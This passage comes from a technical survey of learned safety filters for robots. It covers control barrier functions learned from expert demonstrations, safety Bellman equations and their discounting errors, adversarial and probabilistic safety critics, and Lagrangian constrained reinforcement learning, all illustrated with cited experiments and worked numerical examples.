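The requirements apply only to a finite list of states, but the robot also passes through states in between. To cover those, the proof uses the *Lipschitz constant* $L_h$ of $h$, which is the most $h$ can change per unit of distance. Every state $x$ in the covered region has an expert state $x_i$ within $\varepsilon$ of it, so $h(x)$ and $h(x_i)$ differ by at most $L_h\varepsilon$. If $h(x_i)$ is at least $\gamma_s$ and $L_h\varepsilon$ is no more than $\gamma_s$, then $h(x)$ cannot be negative.

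The same argument works for the other two requirements. The sample spacing must be at most the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant:

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\gamma_s}{L_h}, \qquad \bar\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma_u}{L_h}, \qquad \varepsilon \le \frac{\gamma_d}{L_q}.$$

$\bar\varepsilon$ is the spacing of the samples in the layer, and $L_q$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\dot h(x,u_i) + k\,h(x)$ in $x$, with the expert's action $u_i$ fixed. Under the third condition, the expert's action at $x_i$ satisfies the barrier inequality throughout the ball around $x_i$. Every state in the covered region then has at least one allowed action that satisfies the inequality, so $h$ is a valid CBF there. A filter built on $h$ keeps the robot in the set where $h \ge 0$, provided the equations of motion are correct.

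Larger margins allow wider spacing between samples, but they also make $h$ drop more steeply from $\gamma_s$ at the data to $-\gamma_u$ at the layer, which raises its Lipschitz constant. Robey and colleagues resolve this by waiving the requirement $h \ge \gamma_s$ for expert states within $(\gamma_s+\gamma_u)/L_h$ of the layer. This gives $h$ room to fall but shrinks the kept set.

### Two state variables, then six

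Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions on an artificial system with two state variables, neither of which may exceed 1. The expert moved in circles around the origin with radii from 0.27 to 0.33. Further runs approached these circles from inside and outside, because the expert has to show how to get away from the edge of the data. The learned function was a weighted sum of 200 random features, cosine waves with random frequencies and offsets. The expert samples had a spacing of 0.0167 and the layer samples 0.0333, with margins $\gamma_s = 0.1$, $\gamma_u = 0.3$ and $\gamma_d = 0.01$.

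The formulas above limit the change per unit of distance to 6 for $h$ near the expert states, 9 for $h$ near the layer samples, and 0.6 for the barrier expression. The learned function met these limits at every sample. Strictly, the theorem needs a bound over the whole ball around each sample, but Robey and colleagues used the gradient only at each sample.

The resulting set is a ring with radii of about 0.23 and 0.40, a small part of the region in which both variables stay below 1. The ring is this small because of the layer, whose samples are labeled "unsafe" only because no expert went there. The method therefore excludes harmless states along with dangerous ones, including the middle of the ring, which is plainly safe. If every path from such a hole to a failure has to cross the kept set, the hole is safe too, and the method can leave out the samples labeled unsafe there. This argument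 does not apply outside the ring. In simulation, runs that started well outside the covered region still converged to the ring, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The second example has two aircraft that must stay at least 0.5 units apart. The six state variables are the position and heading of each aircraft, and each learned function is a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One function was trained on demonstrations from 400 random starts, flown by a planner with a hand-derived CBF. The other was trained on demonstrations from people who steered both aircraft in a browser game. Robey and colleagues then started the aircraft facing each other at various points on a circle, where the unfiltered planner would have made them collide. Both learned functions kept the aircraft apart in every case. The hand-derived CBF let them pass closer, so the learned ones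 were more cautious than necessary.

The aircraft example, however, is supported by simulated runs, not a proof. Covering a region of width $r$ with samples at spacing $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $(r/\varepsilon)^d$ samples in $d$ dimensions. The covered ring in the first example is about 56 spacings wide, which gives about 3,000 samples in two dimensions. At the same ratio, six dimensions would take about 30 billion. Robey and colleagues reply that demonstrations cover only the useful part of the state space, which reduces $r$. The number of samples still grows exponentially with $d$.

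Another difficulty is that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, and simple upper bounds are very loose. The third condition also requires a Lipschitz constant for the network's gradient, and Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to estimate it except sampling after training. A formal checker can sometimes verify the conditions by examining the trained function directly.

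### Model errors and camera images

The theorem also assumes exact equations and an exactly measured state. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, replace both assumptions with error bounds. Their *robust output CBF* subtracts an allowance for each error from the barrier expression:

$$\nabla h\cdot(\hat f + \hat g u) + k\,h - \lVert\nabla h\rVert\,(\Delta_f + \Delta_g\lVert u\rVert) - C\,\Delta_x \ge 0.$$

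The first two terms are the usual condition, evaluated at the estimated state with the modelled dynamics $\hat f + \hat g u$. $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_g$ bound the errors of that model, $\Delta_x$ bounds the error of the state estimate, and $C$ bounds how much the rest of the expression can change per unit of error in the state. An action that satisfies the inequality also satisfies the usual condition for every robot and every true state within the bounds. If the bounds are wide, there may be no such action. The measurement must also determine the state uniquely, so two different states must not produce the same image.

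Lindemann and colleagues also relabel the outermost expert states as unsafe, instead of sampling a layer around the data. To find these states, they count how many other states have each one among their 200 nearest neighbours. States at the edge of the data have low counts, so a cut-off on the count identifies them. In the experiments, they relabelled 40% of the demonstrated states as unsafe, although the expert had been safe in all of them.

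They tested the learned barrier on lane keeping in the driving simulator CARLA, where it determined the steering and a built-in controller set the speed. The demonstrations covered a left turn and came from a controller with access to the full state. In the camera version, an 18-layer image network estimated the car's sideways distance from its path, while heading and speed were still given exactly. The barrier network had two layers, of 32 and 16 neurons. With the exact state, the learned controller had one collision on a course that was not in its training data. With the camera, its performance was further from the expert's than with the exact state.

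A valid barrier with correct error bounds would have prevented that collision, so at least one condition of the theorem must have failed. This is not surprising, since Lindemann and colleagues estimated the bounds at 0.1 and their algorithm accepts a function once the conditions hold "satisfactorily", because meeting all of them may be impossible in practice.

### Labels from an inferred constraint

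Both ways of choosing unsafe samples are based only on where the data end. A better label would also reflect why the expert avoided a state. Yang and Sibai (2025) get such labels from constraint inference in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. Combining the two methods makes sense because ideal constraint inference returns the unsafe set, as Qadri and colleagues proved, and training a barrier requires labels for whether each state belongs to that set.

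Their method assumes known dynamics and a reference controller that pursues the task without regard for safety. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the reference controller in simulation and label the visited states with the current constraint network.
2. Train a CBF on these labels with the three-part loss.
3. Run the reference controller again with the CBF as a filter.
4. Retrain the constraint network to tell the filtered runs from the expert's runs.

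Yang and Sibai compared this with the boundary labels of Lindemann and colleagues and with a CBF trained on the true labels. The table gives the percentage of simulated runs that collided (entered the failure set) and, after the slash, the percentage that reached the goal.

| System | Outermost expert states labelled unsafe | Labels from constraint inference | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot that can stop at once | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
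| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at constant speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor with six state variables | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

Treating the edge of the data as dangerous makes the filter too cautious on the point robot, which never collides but rarely makes progress. The filters for the car and the quadrotor fail more seriously, because they also allow collisions in most runs.

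Constraint inference comes close to the true labels on the first three systems, but not on the quadrotor. Part of that gap arises because Yang and Sibai, to save time, trained the CBF only in the last round and picked safe actions from a coarse grid in earlier rounds. Retraining the CBF in every round reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3% but took about 25% longer.

The test conditions also favored the method. The demonstrations came from the same reference controller that the learner knew, corrected by a working CBF, so every deviation from that controller was for safety. A human driver also deviates out of habit. Results depended strongly on the threshold above which a state counts as unsafe, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four systems. Yang and Sibai suggest choosing the threshold on validation data, which presumably requires someone to recognize a failure when it happens,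 even if nobody can define it in advance.

### Finding an action that works

The recorded action may violate the barrier inequality even when another allowed action would satisfy it. Suppose the wall robot is 1.5 m from the wall and approaching at 2 m/s, and its driver brakes at 1.2 m/s², planning to brake harder later. With $k = 1$, the correct function $h = d - v^2/4$ requires braking of at least 1.5 m/s². Full braking would satisfy this, so the function is valid, but the training loss penalizes it because the driver braked less. Training therefore pushes the network away from a correct function to fit the driver's actions.

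There is a way to get an action that is sure to work and stays within the motor limits. So, Serlin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, start from a policy and ask what happens if it stays in control. Let $V^\pi(x)$ be the lowest margin that the robot meets from state $x$ onwards under the policy $\pi$. As the robot follows $\pi$, the stretch of future that remains gets shorter, so the lowest margin in it can stay the same or rise but cannot fall. The policy's own action therefore satisfies the barrier inequality wherever $V^\pi \ge 0$. The motors can carry it out, because $\pi$ only ever chooses allowed actions. (So and colleagues write this with costs and a maximum over time, which reverses the signs.)

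So and colleagues developed these *policy neural CBFs* because it is hard to construct a CBF for an arbitrary system with limited inputs. A less skilful policy gives a smaller kept set, just as a gentle emergency manoeuvre keeps the wall robot further away than necessary. The argument also holds only for the exact $V^\pi$, which training approximates. So and colleagues applied the method in simulation to systems as large as an F-16 jet with 16 state variables, far more than a grid could handle, and on hardware to two quadcopters with tight input limits.

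In *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Liu and Dolan (2023) train the barrier function to respect the motor limits. During training, a critic searches for states where the barrier would require more than the motors can deliver, and a learner then changes the function to remove these counterexamples.

*Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for learning from a fixed log of ordinary driving, which neither of the previous approaches is designed to use. Such a log contains both successful runs and crashes, from drivers of varying skill. The method takes safe states from the successful runs and unsafe states from the moments of collision. States just before a collision are harder to label, because the crash may already have been unavoidable or the driver may have missed a way to avoid it. Yu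 and colleagues therefore leave the last nine time steps before each crash unlabelled and let the method label them.

It labels the remaining states using an *actor* network and an out-of-distribution detector. The actor proposes the action that leads to the safest next state according to the current barrier, and the detector checks whether that next state resembles the labelled data. The detector consists of two classifiers, one biased towards labelling states safe and the other towards labelling them unsafe. If they disagree on a state, it counts as unfamiliar. The current state is labelled "safe" if the next state is both familiar and safe, and "unsafe" otherwise, so labels spread from the known states one step at a time. The actor's action also replaces the recorded one in the derivative part of the loss, so careless driving in the recorded data no longer distorts the barrier.

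For the hardware test, Yu and colleagues drove a wheeled robot by hand among pedestrians for 40 minutes. About 25 of these minutes went into failed runs, on purpose. The state had 11 variables, including the recent positions of a pedestrian. Each method then had 30 runs:

| Method | Successful runs out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Barrier with spread labels and actor | 28 |
| Standard neural CBF | 14 |
| Potential field, which pushes the robot away from obstacles | 24 |
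| ROS 1 navigation software | 24 |
| ROS 2 navigation software | 26 |

The new method did much better than the standard neural CBF, which made the robot loop and take long detours. Yu and colleagues attribute this behavior to the varying caution of the recorded actions and to the states before each crash going unused. The new method beat ordinary navigation software by two to four runs, too few to establish which is safer. The robot's top speed was 0.22 m/s, so its momentum hardly mattered and the difficulty was predicting how people would move. All the new method's failures involved pedestrians who moved in ways not found in the data.

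### Keeping the robot near its data

Pedestrians and the filter's own interventions can both lead to unfamiliar states. The barrier's value is unreliable in these states, and if it is too high, the filter will favor actions that lead to them. One existing method, in-distribution barrier functions, addresses this by labeling as unsafe the states that result from actions the demonstrator would hardly ever take.

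Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, use a softer rule and apply no label at all. From each safe state in the log, their method samples random actions and predicts the next states $x'_v$ with a learned dynamics model. It then adds the term

$$\tau \ln \sum_v e^{\,h(x'_v)/\tau}$$

to the loss. For a small $\tau$ this is close to the highest value of $h$ among the predicted states, so training pushes down whichever outcome the barrier rates best. For states that are in the log, the ordinary terms push back and keep the value up. Unfamiliar states have no such support, so their value sinks. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a method of offline reinforcement learning that keeps a policy from overrating actions it has never seen.

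The extra term changed little when the data were dense. On a simple navigation task with two state variables, the filter had no collisions in 500 runs per policy with or without the term. The term made a difference when the same task used top-down images, which a network first compressed into a latent. Without a filter, an imitation policy collided in 36% of runs and reached the goal in 98%. With a neural CBF that lacked the extra term, it collided in 6% and reached the goal in 68%. With the conservative version, which includes the term, it collided in 0% and reached the goal in 86%. Each combination had only 50 runs, so the two filters differed by three collisions, but the conservative filter also had fewer collisions with the other two policies. Barriers on a latent have other problems, such as margins that change abruptly, which *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* addresses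 with penalties on the gradient.

Tabbara and Sibai tested filters on a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit. They averaged cost over five policies, on a scale where anything below 1 counts as safe. Without a filter, the cost was 1.49. The ordinary neural CBF made the robot less safe, raising the cost to 2.34. The conservative one lowered it to 0.59 and reduced the reward by about 6%. On a hopping robot, both filters helped, with costs of 0.39 and 0.31 compared with 0.74 unfiltered. Tabbara and Sibai suspect that the swimmer drifts further from its data than the hopper does, though they did not measure this directly.

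On each robot, one of the five policies still exceeded the limit even with the conservative filter. The method gives no formal guarantee, and Tabbara and Sibai did not test it on physical robots.

### Learning a barrier by watching

All these methods either need the demonstrator's actions or have to generate their own trial actions with a model of the dynamics. A video or a motion-capture recording contains only states. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, exploit the fact that the barrier condition can do without actions if it compares two successive states $s$ and $s'$:

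$$D(s,s') = h(s') - h(s) + k\,h(s).$$

This is the barrier expression with the rate of change replaced by the change over one time step. A step with $D \ge 0$ satisfies the condition, whatever action produced it.

The method trains $h$ against a learner that tries to imitate the expert. Training raises $D$ on the expert's steps and lowers it on the learner's, and pushes $h$ above zero on the expert's states and below zero on the learner's. A penalty keeps the slope of $D$ close to 1, which serves the same purpose as the Lipschitz limits in the earlier theorem. The learner's reward comes from $D$, so it improves by taking steps that look safe. The learner can be a trained policy or a planner that searches over predicted futures.

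In effect, the method treats everything the expert did as safe and everything the learner did as unsafe. The second assumption is often wrong, since a learner can imitate the expert poorly and still be safe. It also becomes less accurate as the learner improves, because the learner then visits the same states as the expert.

Vishwakarma and colleagues nevertheless found fewer collisions with a barrier. They trained in a simulated maze with walls in random positions and tested with a wall in a new place and direction. Two standard imitation methods, GAIL with a policy and MPAIL with a planner, collided in 20.5% and 12.3% of runs. The versions with a barrier had no collisions, but AIRL, a third standard method, also had none without a barrier. Adding the barrier lowered the planner's reward from 0.455 to 0.338.

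They then moved the trained systems to a real robot without further training and ran 20 trials of each, five in each of four obstacle layouts. GAIL collided in ten trials and MPAIL in six, and neither reached the goal. With the barrier, neither the planner nor the policy collided. The planner reached the goal in 13 trials and the policy in only one, so the policy avoided collisions partly because it did not get far. Zero collisions in 20 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

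Collisions continued throughout training even with the barrier, which is why training took place in simulation. Vishwakarma and colleagues also warn that the method can suppress safe behaviour when the expert shows only a few of the possible ways to do a task. If the expert always passes an obstacle on the left, for example, the robot may learn that the right side is dangerous.

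## Learning a safety value function from rollouts

A robot can fail as often as necessary in a simulator, so a network can learn which states are safe from the outcomes of rollouts, without an expert. The engineer supplies a margin function $\ell$, and the network learns the safety value function $V$, which gives the lowest margin the robot would reach from each state onward if it acted as safely as possible. In principle, this gives the whole safe set, including states that no demonstrator would visit.

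### The safety Bellman equation

The lowest margin from now on is either the margin now or the lowest margin from the next state onwards, whichever is smaller. The robot can't change the margin now, so its safest action is the one that leads to the next state with the highest $V$. If $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under action $u$, then

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_u V(s')\Big\}.$$

This is the safety Bellman equation, which the grid method solves at every grid point.

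In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the current reward plus the value of the next state, whereas this equation takes a minimum instead of a sum. With a sum, high rewards can offset low ones. If a robot's margins during a run are 3, 2, −0.1 and 4 metres, they add up to 8.9, even though the negative margin means the robot has hit something. The minimum, −0.1, shows the collision regardless of the other margins.

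Reinforcement learning solves its own equation by starting from a guess and applying the equation repeatedly. This doesn't work for the safety value function because the update is not a *contraction*, an operation that always brings two different guesses closer together. For a parked robot with a margin of 1, the safety equation is $V = \min\{1, V\}$, which is true of every $V$ up to 1, so a network that starts with the wrong guess of −5 can keep it forever.

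Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into one with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_u V(s')\Big\}.$$

For the parked robot, the only solution is now $V = 1$. In general, taking a minimum or a maximum never increases the largest difference between two guesses at $V$, and multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds of updates reduce any initial error to less than a hundredth of its original size, while with $\gamma = 0.99$ this takes about 460 rounds.

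This makes the equation suitable for Q-learning, which learns a value $Q(s,u)$ for taking action $u$ first and acting as safely as possible afterwards. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, training moves $Q(s,u)$ towards

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{u'} Q(s',u')\Big\}.$$

Computing the target requires only the recorded step and its margin, not a model of the dynamics. Choosing the action with the highest $Q$ also gives a backup policy. Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against analytic and numerical solutions, then applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, about three times as many as grid-based methods can handle.

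### What discounting costs

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. A failure far ahead counts for less because the episode may end before reaching it.

Suppose a robot is sliding towards a ledge and nothing it does can stop it. Its margin is 1 until it goes over and −1 from then on. The true value is −1 all the way. Under the discounted equation, the value one step before the fall is $(1-\gamma) - \gamma = 1 - 2\gamma$, and $k$ steps before it is

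$$V_k = 1 - 2\gamma^k.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this value is −0.06 at six steps from the ledge and +0.04 at seven, so a robot that is bound to fall looks safe seven steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value turns positive at 69 steps. At ten control steps a second, these distances correspond to 0.7 and 6.9 seconds of warning.

The same error affects the robot driving toward a wall. When the robot is 0.9 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and can brake at up to 2 m/s², the true safety value is −0.1 m. With ten time steps per second, the discounted equation gives about +0.2 m for $\gamma = 0.9$ and −0.06 m for $\gamma = 0.99$.

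The discounted value is never below the true value, because the equation mixes in the current margin, which is at least as large as the minimum. If training solved the equation exactly, the filter would never reject a safe state but would accept some states from which failure is unavoidable, which is the worse error for a safety filter.

Changing the task can reverse the direction of the error. In a reach-avoid problem, the robot must reach a target, such as standing still, without failing on the way. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the discounted equation for this problem always gives a subset of the true set, and that this subset grows towards the true set as $\gamma$ rises. An episode that ends before the robot reaches the target counts as a failure.

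For pure avoidance, the usual remedy is to raise $\gamma$ during training. A low value at the start makes the estimates converge quickly, and a higher one later lets them account for failures further ahead. Some short-sightedness remains because $\gamma$ must stay below 1 for the update to be a contraction. Another remedy is to make failure more negative. If the ledge counts as −10 instead of −1, then $V_k = 1 - 11\gamma^k$, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the robot looks safe only when it is at least 23 steps from the ledge, instead of seven. The discounted safe set therefore depends on how failure is scaled, unlike the true safe set.

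*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a critic with the discounted equation and treats a value of at least zero as a necessary and sufficient test of safety. This test is correct only in the limit of $\gamma = 1$. The method does allow a buffer, so an action can count as unsafe even if its value is slightly positive.

### Looking more than one step ahead

Another weakness of Q-learning is that each update passes information about a failure back by only one step, through a network whose estimates are still poor. This matters more on complex robots.

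*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses targets that cover a longer stretch of the recorded run. It draws a random number of steps $n$, with an average of $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 100 steps for $\lambda = 0.99$, and takes the lowest margin recorded over those steps. With probability $\delta^n$, it also includes the network's estimate for the state at the end of the stretch. The update is a contraction for any $\delta$ below 1, and its solution approaches the undiscounted value as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The designer can therefore lengthen the horizon while keeping training stable.

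They tested this on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. The critic evaluated a fixed walking policy, so a state is "doomed" if this policy goes on to fail from it, even if a better one might not. The one-step critic used the discounted equation, with $\gamma$ raised from 0.9 to 0.99. A third critic was trained directly on the outcome of each run, which requires complete runs that clearly end well or badly. The table gives the percentage of doomed states that each critic classified as safe.

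| Test | One-step target | Multi-step target | Complete outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on flat ground, simulated | 49.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Balance on slopes and stairs, simulated | 59.7 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Balance and avoiding obstacles, simulated | 60.5 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Balance when pushed, real robot | 45.2 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| Balance and avoiding thrown balls, real robot | 72.2 | 30.5 | 23.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from using longer stretches. On simulated flat ground, the multi-step critic accepted 47% of doomed states with $\lambda = 0$, 32% when the stretch averaged two steps, and 0.4% when it averaged 20. With $\lambda = 0$, its target is the discounted equation with $\delta$ in place of $\gamma$. However, all critics trained for only 2,000 update steps, which may be too few for a critic that carries information back one step at a time.

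On the real robot, even the better critic missed a fifth to a third of the states that led to failure. In the real balance test, an average horizon of two steps did slightly better than one of 100. Chen and colleagues suspect that long horizons depend on predictable motion, and that motion is hard to predict when sensors are noisy and someone is pushing the robot. They ran the critics only on recorded data, so the experiment didn't test whether the warnings could prevent falls.

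### Discounting without moving the boundary

Several 2026 papers change the equation so that discounting leaves the safe set where it is. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply future margins by $\gamma$ without mixing in the current one. For a single step, this gives

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \gamma \max_u V(s')\Big\}.$$

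The solution is the lowest value of $\gamma^t \ell(s_t)$ along the safest path, where $t$ counts steps. Since $\gamma^t$ is positive, discounting can shrink a negative margin but can't make it positive. When the sliding robot is $k$ steps away, its value is $-\gamma^k$, which is negative at any distance. The factor $\gamma$ still makes the update a contraction.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar reasoning for robots that must reach a base set without failing first. A run that does so in $\tau$ steps scores $\beta^\tau$, where the discount factor $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Any other run scores zero, so the score is positive exactly when the robot arrives safely, however long that takes.

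El-Hajj and colleagues tested their equation on two systems with known dynamics, a point mass with two state variables and a car with three. For the car, which had to avoid a circular region, the learned boundary matched the one from a numerical solver. They leave open whether training always converges with a neural network, because fitting the network after each update can undo the contraction.

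The sign is now correct in theory, but a tiny fitting error can make safe and unsafe states indistinguishable. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the sliding robot has a value of about −0.0007 at 69 steps, while a state that stays safe forever has a value of exactly zero because its discounted margins also shrink towards zero. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore learn yes-or-no answers instead of values. Their first classifier marks states from which the robot can stay safe for one step, the next marks states from which it can reach one of those states, and so on. The labels stay at 0 and 1 however long the horizon.

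They compared their method with that of El-Hajj and colleagues on a car with three state variables and an obstacle:

| Method | Doomed states accepted (%) | Safe states refused (%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 0.42 | 0.62 | 46 seconds |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.91 | 50 minutes |
| FISOR, which learns a discounted value from a fixed log | 0.00 | 5.52 | 84 seconds |

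Both new methods are accurate here and differ mainly in training time. The classifiers settled after 20 to 23 steps, so this car example hardly tests the long horizons at which shrinking values would cause problems. FISOR's errors are all false refusals. Solving the discounted equation exactly would produce only false acceptances, so these errors probably come from the data or the fitting.

### Fitting the differential equation directly

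If engineers know the dynamics, they can train a network without any rollouts. In continuous time, the safety Bellman equation becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Let $V(x,t)$ be the lowest margin between time $t$ and a final time $T$ when the robot acts as safely as it can. With dynamics $\dot x = f(x,u)$, it satisfies

$$\min\Big\{\ell(x) - V,\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \nabla V \cdot f(x,u)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = \ell(x).$$

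Either the current margin is the lowest, so $V = \ell$, or the lowest margin comes later and $V$ stays constant along the safest path.

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) draws random states and times, computes the network's derivatives there, and trains the network until the left-hand side is close to zero. The network uses sine functions instead of the usual activations because they represent gradients well. Training needs neither a grid nor a discount factor. Bansal and Tomlin applied it to a problem with nine state variables, in which several vehicles avoid collisions, and to one with ten, in which two cars share a narrow passage.

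$V$ can have the wrong sign in some places even when the average error in the equation is small. El-Hajj and colleagues point out that this kind of training enforces the equation only locally. An error near the final time can therefore spread to all earlier times, which is one reason later methods correct the trained value with sampled rollouts. The training also needs explicit dynamics, so it cannot be used for many contact-rich tasks even though a simulator is available.

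### Training against an adversary

Everything so far assumes that the simulator is right. To guard against its errors, engineers can let the disturbance $d$ always do its worst within set limits:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_u \min_d V(s')\Big\}.$$

The disturbance comes second, so it can depend on the robot's action. If it can reduce the wall robot's braking of 2 m/s² by up to 0.5 m/s², the robot needs 1.33 m instead of 1 m to stop from 2 m/s, so the safe set shrinks.

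*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains a second policy to choose disturbances that lower the safety value, while the robot's policy learns to raise it. This avoids a slow search for the worst disturbance at every step. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac tested the method on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compare the result with a numerical solution. Their filter simulates the backup policy from the next state and accepts the proposed action only if the outcome stays safe under every allowed disturbance, so safety doesn't depend on the learned value.

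Training the two policies against each other can also fail to converge, with each continually adjusting to the other. *MAGICS* (2024) uses training updates that account for how the critic and both policies affect one another, and proves that training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. Its experiments included a real four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The learned value can still be wrong after training converges. If the adversary hasn't learned the worst push, the critic will overestimate safety in the states where that push matters.

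### Predicting the probability of failure instead

Many safety critics predict how likely the robot is to fail, without considering how narrowly it will avoid failure. SQRL, a method for safe reinforcement learning, has a critic of this kind. For a given policy, the discounted probability of failure is $p = 1$ in the failure set, and elsewhere

$$p(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(s')\big],$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the policy's actions and the random next states. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) gives the discount an exact meaning. If the episode ends at random with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, then $1-p$ is the probability that it ends without a failure.

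For the sliding robot, $p = \gamma^k$, so the discounted worst-margin value is $1 - 2p$. This relation holds whenever the margin is always 1 or −1 and both critics evaluate the same policy. The two critics differ when the margin is graded, because the worst-margin critic then also learns from near misses. The failure-probability critic needs only a record of when the robot failed, not a margin function, which helps when a harm is easy to recognize but hard to measure.

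The thresholds also differ. The natural threshold for a worst margin is zero, and a designer can add a buffer in the margin's units, such as 10 cm. For a probability, the designer has to choose an acceptable limit. With a limit of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the critic flags the sliding robot as unsafe 21 steps before it fails, compared with six for a worst-margin critic with a threshold of zero. But discounting makes $p$ lower than the robot's actual risk, so a robot that is certain to fail in 20 steps has a $p$ of only 0.12. Wang and Zhang define the safe set without discounting, as the states where the best policy has a failure probability of zero. A network will rarely output exactly zero, so the limit has to be higher in practice, which allows some risk.

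A critic trained on one policy can rate a state as unsafe even when a better policy could avoid failure from there. Suppose the wall robot is 3 m away at 2 m/s and its policy never brakes. At ten steps a second, it will hit the wall in 15 steps, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ its $p$ is 0.86, even though braking now would stop it 2 m from the wall. A filter should therefore use a critic that evaluates either the backup policy or the safest possible policy. Worst-margin critics trained on a fixed policy, like the one on the humanoid, have the same problem.

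Random outcomes cause more trouble for the worst-margin critic. Suppose an action on a wet floor makes the robot skid one time in ten, and $V$ is −0.1 m after a skid and 2 m otherwise. Q-learning averages these outcomes to 1.79 m, so the filter accepts the action. A failure-probability critic estimates a risk of up to 0.1, which the designer can reject. An adversarial critic gives −0.1 m if the skid is within the adversary's limits, no matter how rare it is. Hsu and colleagues warn that a probabilistic guarantee can still allow extreme events because they are so unlikely.

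### The value function as a barrier

The exact $V$ can serve as a control barrier function (CBF) because of the safety Bellman equation, which sets $V(s)$ to the smaller of the current safety margin and $\max_u V(s')$. $V(s)$ therefore never exceeds $\max_u V(s')$, so some action always keeps $V$ from decreasing, which is more than the barrier condition requires.

In discrete time, a barrier filter accepts an action if

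$$V(s') \ge (1-k)\,V(s),$$

with $k$ between 0 and 1. For $k = 1$ this is the switching filter, and smaller values make the filter intervene earlier. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses adversarial reinforcement learning to obtain barriers that also allow for disturbances.

The discounted value function from Fisac and colleagues is not a valid CBF in general. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the sliding robot has a value of 0.04 seven steps from the ledge, and no action can keep it from falling to −0.06 at the next step. The version from El-Hajj and colleagues keeps the correct boundary but is zero throughout the safe set. The barrier condition then reduces to $V(s') \ge 0$ for every $k$, so the filter intervenes as late as a switching filter.

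## Training the policy under a safety constraint

A safety filter corrects a policy from outside. Engineers can also build the safety limit into the policy's training, so that it proposes fewer dangerous actions. The usual starting point is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which limits the average cost to a budget $B$. A CMDP needs only a count of harms, so it suits large policies that act on camera images, for which nobody can write a margin function by hand.

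### A price on harm

The standard algorithm turns the budget into a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost, called the Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts this price during training. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy many times and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the average cost per run, $\bar C$, and train one network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost.
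3. Update the price to $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar C - B))$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
4. Update the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

The most common version, PPO-Lagrangian, performs the last step with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a busy corridor or a detour around it. The shortcut earns a reward of 10 but leads to a crash 30% of the time, while the detour earns 9.2 and never leads to a crash. The limit is 0.1 crashes per run, $\eta$ is 5, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ starts at 2. The shortcut's penalized reward is $10 - 2 \times 0.3 = 9.4$, so the policy takes it, and $\lambda$ rises to $2 + 5 \times (0.3 - 0.1) = 3$. This lowers the shortcut's penalized reward to 9.1, and the policy switches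 to the detour. With no crashes, $\lambda$ falls to 2.5, the shortcut's penalized reward rises to 9.25, and the policy switches back. Then $\lambda$ rises to 3.5, falls to 3 and then 2.5 over two rounds of detours, and the cycle repeats.

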